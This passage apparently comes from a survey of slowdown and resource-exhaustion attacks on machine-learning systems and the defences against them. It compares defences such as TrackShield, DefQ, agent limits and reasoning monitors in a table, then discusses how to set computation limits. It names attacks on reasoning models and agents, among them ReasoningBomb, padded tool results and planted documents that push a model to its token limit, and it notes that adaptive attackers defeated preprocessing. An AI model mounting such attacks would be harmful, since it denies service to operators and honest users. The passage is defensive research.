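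The preprocessing became useless once attackers adapted to it, while the limits on agents still held and attackers could use only what those limits allowed. DefQ restored early exits for at least 85% of images under DeepSloth, and PDM-Pure, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations, brought the number of boxes back to normal for all four NMS attacks. These favourable results for other kinds of preprocessing deserve caution because the attackers did not optimise against the defences.

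The survey's statement fits TrackShield and PD3F. An adaptive attacker couldn't make TrackShield compare more than 564 pairs per frame, but could target re-identification or another stage that TrackShield doesn't limit.

The table compares the main defences. The figures for the limit between detector and tracker, training on altered text, DefQ, pruning and CoT-Valve come from the survey.

| Defence | Attack | Measured result | Adaptive attacker | Main cost or weakness |
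|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit of 4K tokens instead of 32K | ReasoningBomb | Honest throughput falls by 29% instead of 50% | None reported | Cuts off long answers |
| TrackShield | SlowTrack | Tracking time 139.9 → 6.3 ms | None reported | Nearly all real objects missed under attack |
| Limit between detector and tracker | TrackFlood | Slowdown of 1.08–1.17 → 1.01–1.03 times | None reported | Drops 33–58% of ordinary detections |
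| Limit of 10 reported boxes | Four NMS attacks | 152–300 → 6–8 boxes | None reported | Doesn't limit NMS work |
| Bounded Escalation with overall cap | GateDrain | Honest users' p99 latency 1,738 → 85 ms | Yes, with 250 false identities | Refuses 52% of honest unauthenticated requests |
| Limits on agents' context, calls and spending | Padded tool results | Stopped all 41 recorded attacks | Offline only | First version cut off all 60 long workflows |
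| PD3F | AutoDoS | Up to 500% more honest throughput | None reported | 40% slower on one model without an attack |
| Spreading favoured experts over 8 processors | Repetitive text | Highest load 2.4 → 1.3 times a balanced share (Qwen3) | None reported | Helps less with more processors |
| Training on altered text | SlowBERT | Average exit at layer 11.5 → 6.1–6.4 | None reported | Accuracy falls by 8–18 points |
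| DefQ | DeepSloth | At least 85% of images exit early again | None reported | Similar methods failed against adaptive attacks |
| Twelve kinds of preprocessing | GateDrain | At best, 99.9% → 85.6% of images sent to the cloud | Yes, back to at least 99.8% | Accuracy falls by up to 6.1 points |
| Pruning the network | Sponge poisoning | Energy overhead about 4 → 1.3 times | None reported | Lower accuracy |
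| CoT-Valve | None | 741 → 225 reasoning tokens | None reported | No maximum |
| Joint input and output detector | ReasoningBomb | Flags 1.6% of prompts | None reported | Flags 1.1% of honest contest problems |
| Step-by-step reasoning monitor | OverThink, Deadlock and others | Finds the first error in up to 87% of faulty chains | None reported | Adds a second model's work |

### Choosing a limit

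The argument for limits on computation is that they apply to every input, so an attacker can't get around them by disguising a hostile puzzle as a legitimate one. A detector has to tell the two apart, and an attacker can keep trying until it fails. A limit also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If it covers every computationally intensive stage, the operator can calculate the maximum amount of work in advance.

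Limiting the computation allowed per request harms honest users with unusual requests. If 99% of ordinary requests stay under the limit, a service that receives a million of them a day will cut off 10,000. These will often be the hardest questions, for which users most wanted a reasoning model.

Several limits together affect more people than any one of them does alone. TrackShield uses six limits, two for each stage, each set at the 99th percentile of ordinary video. In its accuracy test, at least one limit took effect on 11.2% of ordinary frames.

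A limit is easier to choose for some tasks than for others. A road scene has a plausible maximum number of vehicles, so a detector can have a fixed limit with some room to spare. But nobody knows in advance how much reasoning a legitimate question will need. Gu and colleagues therefore prefer budgets that adapt to a question's difficulty, but such budgets will also give more tokens to a puzzle that an attacker has made difficult. With agents, a program can sometimes check progress before raising the limit, which partly solves this problem.

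A token limit can even help an attacker who wants to deny someone an answer, since a planted document can make a model reach the limit before it responds.
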